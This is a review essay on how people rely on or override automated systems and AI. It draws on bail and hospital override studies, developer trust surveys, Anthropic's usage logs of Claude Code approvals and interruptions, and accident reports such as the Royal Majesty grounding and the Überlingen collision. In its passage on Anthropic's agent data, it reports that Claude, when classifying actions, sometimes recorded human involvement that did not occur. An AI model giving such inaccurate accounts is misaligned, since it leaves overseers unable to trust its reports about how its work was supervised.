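Businesses can often measure the result of an override more directly than courts can. In a field experiment published in 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions. The merchants' overrides lowered profits overall but raised them for products whose sales were still growing, plausibly because new products have short sales histories. A merchant who talks to mechanics may know things about a new product that aren't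 in the data, but she would have little to add about a brake pad that has sold steadily for years.

In warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, packers receive instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to arrange the items. Jiankun Sun and colleagues reported in 2022 that packers sometimes departed from these instructions because they had information the algorithm lacked, for example that a coat can be squashed. At other times they took a bigger box because the prescribed arrangement was too fiddly. Overrides of the second kind waste cardboard, but they are also evidence that the instructions were impractical, so banning them might slow packing.

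Hiring is closer to bail, because an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires. They also cite research on medical guidelines, which raise the same question even though they aren't algorithms. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and many doctors did no better than chance. But another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't apply.

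Hospital prescribing software produces far more overrides than any court. It warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and they dismiss most of the warnings. Researchers usually assess these overrides by asking experts to review the patients' charts and judge whether each was appropriate. This measure can make a careless doctor look good. If 90 of 100 alerts are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who dismisses all 100 unread will score 90%. A colleague who reads them all and dismisses only the irrelevant ones will score 100%, which looks only slightly better even though she avoided ten dangers that he ignored. Measuring the share of important alerts that each doctor heeds would show the difference between them much more clearly.

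### Knowledge, feedback and the cost of deviating

These jobs differ in what people know, what they find out afterwards, and what they risk by overriding.

| Setting | What the person may know and the system doesn't | What the person finds out later | What overriding can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Details of the charge, mental health, housing | Outcomes only for people released, and often only another judge sees them | Public blame if a released defendant commits a crime |
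| Sentencing | Culpability and personal circumstances | Reoffending, sometimes years later | A written explanation for leaving the guidelines |
| Child welfare | What the caller said | Findings only for families investigated | A supervisor's approval, for the highest scores |
| Packing | How the items really fit | Whether the box closes, within seconds | A little time or a larger box |
| Drug alerts | The patient's history and past reactions | Often nothing, because most harm is rare or delayed | A click, or a typed reason |

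Professionals need information the algorithm lacks to make a useful override, but having it isn't enough. The bail judges all had the same kind of report, which included information the algorithm didn't have, yet most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm. The call workers could check a faulty score against records and a fresh account of events, which may be easier than the judges' task of predicting what a stranger will do over several months.

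Poor feedback makes it hard for a judge to learn which details matter. She hears nothing about the people she detained, and a released defendant who is arrested again will usually appear before another judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. On its own, this could make matters worse, because a judge who heard only about these defendants might start detaining everyone who resembled them. She would also need to hear about similar people who came back to court on time.

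The more prompts professionals receive, the less thought they can give each one. A call worker can spend time on one family, but a doctor who faces dozens of warnings in a shift has to decide quickly which to read. Like people in the alarm experiments, the doctor may start to ignore true warnings along with false ones. If every override required a typed reason, it would take more work to ignore any alert, whether useful or not.

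Professionals can become less willing to override an algorithm even when they have learned nothing new. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had more reason to fear blame for releasing someone the algorithm had flagged, and had probably not become more convinced by it.

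A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in borderline cases. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions did not, so the judges weren't responding to new information about risk. Albright argues that judges face milder consequences for a mistake when they can point to a recommendation that agreed with them.

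Virginia designed its separate risk score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those rated high-risk. But after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter on average, and their chance of going to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer giving a shorter sentence when they could cite a low score, and several judges told them so.

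Relying on a score can also be risky, however. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores, since a score that misrepresents a defendant can discredit the judge who used it. This may help to explain why radiologists came to follow automated advice more with experience, while judges came to follow it less. Radiologists can also often look at the scan again and see the clot, while a judge may never find out whether the score was right. Over two years, the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected fewer and fewer of the AI's findings. In Virginia, where one judge replied "I also don't go to psychics" when asked about using the tool, judges spared 45% to 50% of low-risk offenders from jail or prison in the early years of the score, but only 35% to 40% later.

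### Do overrides widen or narrow disparities?

Both an algorithm and the people who override it can treat groups unequally. A finding of unequal treatment also depends on whether researchers compare everyone in each group, people with the same risk score, or people who would have behaved the same way.

Judges in Virginia used their discretion to limit a risk score's effect on young defendants, but in some courts their discretion also widened racial disparities. Young defendants had high scores, and if judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by about 15 percentage points relative to older people. With judges free to deviate, it rose by only 4 points. But judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare a Black defendant with a high score from incarceration than a white defendant with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found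 no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, but in the courts that responded to it most, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 points relative to white defendants'. Part of that increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part from the way judges used their discretion.

In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk score. In an earlier draft, Albright (2023) reports that these recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, which means they helped white defendants more.

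A racial gap in bail decisions can grow even if every judge treats all races alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Suppose judges in two counties grant lenient bail to 40% of defendants of each race. The first county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the second has 500 of each. If only the first county's judges follow new lenient recommendations, their rate might rise to 60% for both races. The combined rate for the two counties would then be 53% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants. A rule against unequal overrides by individual judges wouldn't close this gap, but getting the second county's judges to follow the recommendations might.

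In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the bail judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. However, reactions to shocking cases widened racial disparities. After a hearing about an unrelated violent crime, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

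The evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial and economic disparities in decisions to investigate, and some other research suggests that caseworkers' overrides can reduce racial gaps. But the people in these studies had different evidence and goals from the judges. To learn whether its own staff's overrides are fair, a county would have to record the score, the decision and the reason for each override, and compare how staff treated families with similar evidence against them.

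## Surveys and usage logs of AI assistants

Court and hospital records show what professionals did with a system's advice, but rarely what they thought of it. Surveys of AI users record opinions, but rely on users' own accounts of their behaviour. Companies that run AI assistants log what users do and have begun to publish some of the results.

### What people say they trust and use

For the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Their *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that 66% of people regularly and intentionally used AI for personal, work or study purposes. Only 46% were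 willing to trust AI systems (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*). At least 20% of people therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

These answers don't necessarily conflict. "AI systems" covers both chatbots that draft emails and programs that turn down loan applications, and someone may use the first every day but think of the second when a survey asks about trust. About half of the respondents also said they didn't feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used. And willingness to trust is closer to what Lee and See call an intention than to an attitude.

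Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work. About 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly, and 46% distrusted it. The survey drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), but only about 33,000 people answered this question.

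In 2024, 43% of respondents trusted the output of AI tools (*Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, The Decoder) and 31% distrusted it (Shein, 2025, *Stack Overflow*). The share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% that year to 84% in 2025, when 78.5% were already using them. Since only 21.5% were not using them in 2025, at least 24% of respondents must have used AI tools while distrusting their accuracy.

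The 2026 survey collected 30,903 valid responses between June and August, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. Almost half of the respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it for important decisions. Neither figure can be compared with the 33% from 2025, because these answers describe when developers trust AI.

Stack Overflow also changed its question about use, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). It used to ask about AI tools in the "development process", but in 2026 it asked about tools or agents in people's "role at work" and let them select several kinds. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that about 17% said they used none. That implies slightly more use than in 2025, but the new wording could explain the difference.

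Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. A fall in trust from one year to the next could therefore partly reflect a change in who answered. A sample of 30,000 makes random error small but does not correct for such a change.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

Much of the fall in trust may come from a change in who answered the question. In 2024 Stack Overflow asked only people who already used AI tools, but in 2025 non-users answered too. If every non-user in 2025 distrusted the output, about 42% of users trusted it and 31% distrusted it, almost the same as in 2024. Some non-users probably didn't distrust it, so trust among users may still have fallen, though probably by less than in the published figures. Part of any such fall could come from sceptics who weren't counted in 2024 because they only started using AI later,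 perhaps under pressure from their employers.

People who already used AI may also have lost trust as they saw more of the tools' mistakes. In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. If developers had begun giving AI harder work, they could have seen more errors and trusted it less even as the tools improved.

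Developers may still use an AI assistant they distrust. Suppose a developer expects an AI's draft to be right only 40% of the time. A right draft saves her 30 minutes, and a wrong one takes her 10 minutes to check and discard. Over ten tasks she saves 120 minutes and loses 60, so she gains an hour from a tool she would truthfully say she distrusts. But this depends on her noticing the bad drafts. If she missed a single mistake and later spent two hours fixing it, she would lose more time than she had gained.

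Developers also seem to choose tasks for AI by whether they can catch its mistakes before they do harm. Among those who ruled out AI for at least one kind of task in 2025, 76% ruled it out for deploying and monitoring software, where a mistake can affect customers at once. Only 29% ruled it out for writing code, which they can test first. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See described. Neither a single question about trust in "AI tools" nor the Jian scale's statements about "the system" can capture it.

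Individuals who use AI more often still seem to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey in which 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with it, compared with 38% of daily users. People may use AI more because they trust it, or they may come to trust it by using it often. Either could be true while average trust falls across the profession.

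Developers may not check AI-generated code as carefully as their distrust of it suggests. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's saved history).

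The gap looks alarming partly because of the words "fully" and "always". A developer who thinks the code is right 99% of the time doesn't "fully" trust it, and one who skips the check only for throwaway scripts doesn't "always" check. Sonar also has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, 58% of the developers who had tried AI used it for mission-critical services, and the survey doesn't show whether those developers were the ones who checked.

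### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

Usage logs don't rely on people to describe their own habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run programs on a developer's computer as well as suggest code. Such agents have spread quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 14% of the company's survey respondents used AI agents at work every day in 2025, and that 37% did in a separate survey in April 2026.

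By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can let the agent work without any manual approval, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic compared people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
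| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer.

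The change could also mean that users have become less careful. Someone who has watched an agent succeed hundreds of times may stop checking it, as participants in the flight experiments did when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Interruptions aren't a reliable sign of vigilance. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were made to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

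The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may also come from longer turns. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute on average and an experienced user's last two. In 100 minutes of the agent's work, the new user would interrupt five times and the experienced user 4.5 times, so the experienced user would interrupt slightly less often despite the higher rate per turn. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

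Individual users may not have changed at all. To reach 750 sessions between the September cut-off and the study's publication in February, a person had to average almost five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to let the agent run from the start, while more cautious people may have used it less and never reached 750 sessions. Part of the change may also come from settings, since everyone starts with manual approval and some people take a while to switch it off.

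New users who approve each step manually are not necessarily careful. They might click "yes" 40 times without reading, much as a doctor might dismiss every drug alert unread.

### Data that could separate the two explanations

To tell whether users are supervising less carefully or in a better way, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and record more than approvals and interruptions.

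| What to record | If users are taking less care | If users are supervising differently |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's serious mistakes that users stop or correct | Falls with experience | Stays the same or rises |
| When interruptions happen | Long after a mistake, or for unrelated reasons | Soon after the agent goes wrong |
| Where users allow automatic approval | Everywhere | Mainly where they can test or undo the work |
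| What users do during long turns | Rarely look at the agent's actions | Check the riskier actions |

The share of mistakes that users catch matters most, but it is the hardest to measure because someone has to find out which actions were wrong, including those nobody interrupted. Researchers could trace later bugs back to the sessions that produced them, or have independent programmers review a random sample of accepted work. They should also count the actions that users reject at the approval prompt. Otherwise, a user who switches from rejecting bad actions to interrupting them would seem more vigilant without catching more mistakes.

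Anthropic's logs of its own employees come a little closer to measuring calibration. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Well-calibrated users should intervene less often as an agent improves. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know far more about the product than most customers.

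Data from agents that other companies built on Claude give more reason for concern. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also warns that Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But people may have reviewed some of the work later, outside the records Anthropic could see.

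Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It may be right, but it sells agents that such rules would slow down, and its study doesn't compare how many harmful actions each kind of supervision prevents. The results also may not extend to work other than programming, because developers can run a program to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's legal or medical advice may take as much expertise as producing it.

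### Feeling faster and being faster

Many developers are confident that AI saves them time. JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. Among regular AI users, 76% said they coded faster, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report. But 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42% said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. These answers don't show the net effect because they don't measure how much time developers gained or lost on each activity.

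METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to measure how AI use affects software developers' speed. According to Libnanews, it studied 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in large open-source projects, which they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had, but they took longer on the tasks where they could use it.

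A developer who finishes a task with AI never learns how long it would have taken without AI. She may instead judge the tool by how hard the work felt, and 48% of the regular users in the JetBrains survey said that AI reduced their mental effort. She can use a system for months without getting feedback that would correct her opinion of it, just as bail judges never learn what detained defendants would have done if released.

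A 2025 paper combined three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, that randomly gave some of 4,867 developers access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Libnanews reports that those who used it completed about 26% more tasks per week, though the estimates for the individual companies were imprecise. This is compatible with METR's result. METR's developers already knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from an assistant, and a count of completed tasks doesn't measure the quality of the work.

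METR's trial is also a poor guide to how current tools affect developers' speed, because it tested tools from early 2025. Early results from a follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI. If developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, a trial will underestimate its benefit. Even with better tools, developers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed, since they can't see how long a task would have taken them alone.

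## Accident investigations

Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure from recorders, wreckage and interviews, so they can show step by step how people came to rely on a system that was wrong, or to reject one that was right. Usage logs cover many ordinary sessions but contain little detail about each one.

### The Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), which describes a chain of errors that began with a loose cable.

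The cable connected the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship sideways at an average of only about half a nautical mile per hour.

The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small type, but it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officers usually sat. The receiver also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The map at the console therefore continued to show the ship on its planned route.

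The NTSB's report states that the crew failed to notice the error for "more than 34 hours", which fits the time since the ship left the pier. By the report's timings, the failure lasted about 33 and a half hours, from the first loss of signal at 12:52 to the grounding at 22:25 the next day, with a recovery of a few minutes near the start.

The officers had several ways to discover the error.

| Check | Why it didn't reveal the error |
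|---|---|
| Plotting the ship's position on a chart every hour | The officers took the positions from the same GPS receiver |
| An alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate | Both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed |
| A depth alarm, normally set to 3 metres at sea | It was still at 0, the setting for harbours |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
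| The first buoy on the route into Boston | The chief officer saw a different buoy on the radar when and where he expected this one |
| The second buoy | The second officer didn't see it but told the captain he had |

The depth alarm might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Loran-C would have revealed the error much earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because a steady drift would already have put them about 14 miles apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two.

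The officers had some reason to trust the map. The GPS had been reliable for more than three years, and its earlier failures had usually set off the loud autopilot alarm and made the map jump. They had learned to treat the alarm's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. But the alarm could only detect a difference between two positions, and this failure made them the same.

In the last two hours, lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He also told the captain that he had seen the second buoy when he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. He used the map to explain away evidence that it was wrong, and his false answer made the captain's check on the ship's progress useless.

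### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, the two systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio messages and radar. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

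| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begins to descend, and TCAS instructs them to climb | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they do |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
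| 21:35:19 | | The crew tells the controller they are descending |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that the controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. The copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The navigator thought the other aircraft would pass beneath them, which would have been a reason not to descend. The controller then reported traffic ahead to their right, although the Boeing was on their left. The error may have made them wonder whether there was a third aircraft.

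TCAS could have revealed the controller's mistake. The crew overrode its correct output, which is under-reliance, but they did so to obey a person whose job was to give them orders. The collision came 36 seconds after the first instruction to climb, so the crew needed a rule, set in advance, for which source to follow.

At the time of the Überlingen collision, the rules didn't make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The BFU found that the TCAS regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and the national rules and company instructions based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ICAO's rules on how pilots should respond to TCAS were ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted them differently. The Tupolev's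 operations manual forbade manoeuvres against TCAS in one passage, but in another it emphasised the controller's role and called TCAS an additional aid. ICAO has since made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else.

A clear rule matters because TCAS can coordinate two aircraft only if both crews follow its advisories. The Boeing's crew followed theirs and still died. A controller who doesn't know which advisories TCAS has issued can easily send one aircraft into the path of the other.

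The controller was also working alone. The company that ran Swiss air traffic control had for years tolerated one controller resting on quiet nights while the other worked. The BFU listed this among the causes, along with the controller's late reaction and the crew's decision to descend.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

The Royal Majesty's officers had an inaccurate map, and the Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions. The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, could have gotten clearer information by watching the road, but she was looking away from it.

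On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official report on her death. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The driving system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to Fortune (2019), the NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

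The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened, Smart Cities Dive reports. For the previous 4.4 seconds, it had been tracking an object it couldn't classify consistently, but this uncertainty didn't trigger braking. Uber's car was a modified Volvo, and the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving.

Uber relied on the operator to step in when the system failed. A camera inside the car recorded her looking for a long time towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The recording shows that she was relying on the car, but not why. She may have been confident that it would stop for a pedestrian, or she may have been bored and not thought about the risk. Her task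 resembled those in the complacency experiments, in which people with other things to do stopped checking a system that rarely changed.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's claim is right, better software could have prevented the death even with an inattentive operator.

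### Hands-free driving on motorways

Millions of drivers now supervise automation in their own cars, much as the paid operator in Tempe did, but without training for it. In 2026 the NTSB reported on two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked beforehand. The first crash killed one person in San Antonio in February 2024, and the second killed two people in Philadelphia eight days later.

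The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a weakness in how the cars monitored drivers' attention. A camera followed the driver's eyes, and a timer triggered a warning if the driver looked away from the road for too long, but even a brief glance back reset the timer. With a five-second limit, a driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second would watch the road for less than seven seconds in a minute without getting a warning. The camera also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

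The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the car's navigation screen, and the NTSB attributed this to overreliance on the automation. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone and was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB again cited overreliance, and also found that Ford had contributed by letting the system operate at that speed.

In both cases the NTSB inferred overreliance mainly from what the drivers did. People also use phones and drive drunk in cars without automation, so the crashes alone don't show how much BlueCruise increased the drivers' inattention. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often the same drivers look away on similar roads with the system on and off.

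### How often the same trust does no harm

These investigations are good evidence of how accidents happen. The report on the Royal Majesty shows why the alarm stayed silent, which no survey of sailors' trust could have revealed. The Überlingen report shows how two instructions could conflict with no clear rule for choosing between them. One well-documented case proves that a design can fail in a particular way, and it often justifies fixing the design.

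Accident investigations alone can't establish how risky a habit is, because investigators rarely study the voyages on which the same habit did no harm. Suppose officers skip the comparison between GPS and Loran-C on 90,000 voyages, nine of which end in a grounding, and make it on 10,000 voyages, one of which does. Investigators would find that the check was missing in nine out of ten groundings, and it would look like the main cause, even though the risk is one in 10,000 whether or not officers make the check. The reports suggest that the check helps, since Loran-C showed the Royal Majesty's correct position, but they can't be used to estimate how much it reduces accidents across a fleet.

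The number of crashes involving driver assistance systems is uncertain. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how they learned about crashes and how many they reported, so the federal data were probably incomplete. Interpreting even a full count would require knowing how far people drive with these systems on and how closely they watch the road while doing so.

### Hindsight and blame

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s by asking people to judge how likely various outcomes of an event had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than those who didn't. Accident investigators and their readers can show the same bias because they always know the outcome.

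Before the Royal Majesty ran aground, its lookouts reported a yellow light and several red lights. The yellow light was a less obvious warning than it seems in hindsight, because the buoys on the intended route also had flashing yellow lights and the second officer could reasonably have thought it was one of them. His failure to act on the red lights is harder to excuse, because they were on radio towers that ships on that route can't normally see. The NTSB judged that he could reasonably have ignored a radio call from a fishing boat to a cruise ship, even though it gave a position about 17 miles from where he thought he was.

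Investigators could reduce hindsight bias by giving experienced officers the information the crew received, in the order it arrived, without revealing how the voyage ended. They would need to mix in records of voyages that ended safely, or the officers would guess that something was about to go wrong.

Critics of the word "overtrust" say it blames operators for faults in design and organisation. The grounding of the Royal Majesty partly supports them. The NTSB put the officers' overreliance first in its statement of probable cause, but it also named poor training and poor design. It concluded that the ship probably wouldn't have grounded if the automation had suited the people using it. The ship also wouldn't have grounded if an officer had acted on the Loran-C position. Both can be true, because removing any one of an accident's causes might have prevented it.

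Asking whether other competent people would have made the same mistake helps separate design faults from personal ones. All three watch officers and the captain missed the letters on the GPS receiver for more than a day, which is good evidence that the display was at fault. Only one of them claimed to have seen a buoy he hadn't seen, and the display doesn't explain that. In both BlueCruise crashes, the driver of a car just ahead had swerved to avoid the stationary vehicles, though the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver therefore had some chance of avoiding a collision, but this doesn't excuse a monitoring system that let inattentive drivers carry on.

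The two explanations also lead to different remedies. If an accident report stops at "overtrust", the obvious response is to tell people to be more careful. The autopilot's manufacturer had in effect already done this by warning in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly. The GPS receiver had a switch for an external alarm, and connecting it would have alerted the crew soon after they left Bermuda, however much they trusted the map. The BFU states that its investigations exist to prevent accidents and not to assign blame. For that purpose, investigators who find "overtrust" still have to explain why relying on the system seemed reasonable to the people who did it.

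## Tests of designs meant to improve reliance

Besides simply telling people to be more careful, researchers have tried changing what a system shows its users and what it requires them to do. Most of the best-known experiments were done between 2018 and 2024 and used AI that was either simulated or much weaker than current systems. Several studies from 2026 examine similar ideas.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories and online panels. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found no field studies. Researchers most often checked whether people gave a reliable system higher trust ratings than an unreliable one, but people can do this and still trust both systems far too much. Only 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal level of reliance.

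### Showing the system's confidence

Many AI systems can attach a probability to each answer. A user who sees these probabilities could accept the answers most likely to be right and use her own judgement for the rest.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people use census data such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person made 40 predictions and, for each one, chose between their own answer and a model's. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

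Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every level. The display therefore improved what Lee and See call resolution, but the final answers were no more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who did worse than the model at every level of confidence, so when they rejected an uncertain answer, their own was on average no better.

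A confidence figure also has to be accurate. Suppose a system is right in 75% of cases and displays 90% confidence in half of all cases and 60% in the other half. A user who is right 70% of the time follows the system when it displays 90% and uses her own answer when it displays 60%.

| | System's real accuracy at "90%" | System's real accuracy at "60%" | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
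| Accurate figures | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Meaningless figures | 75% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Reversed figures | 60% | 90% | 65% |

She would do better to copy the system every time if the figures were meaningless, and to ignore the system if they were reversed. Even accurate figures wouldn't help if she were right in only 55% of the cases marked 60%, because her final accuracy would again be 72.5%. Something like this probably happened in the income experiment.

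Zhang and colleagues had checked that their model's figures were accurate, but developers can't assume that theirs will be. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had to correct their text classifier's figures before displaying them.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied quiz players who had less reliable confidence figures to work with. In two tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

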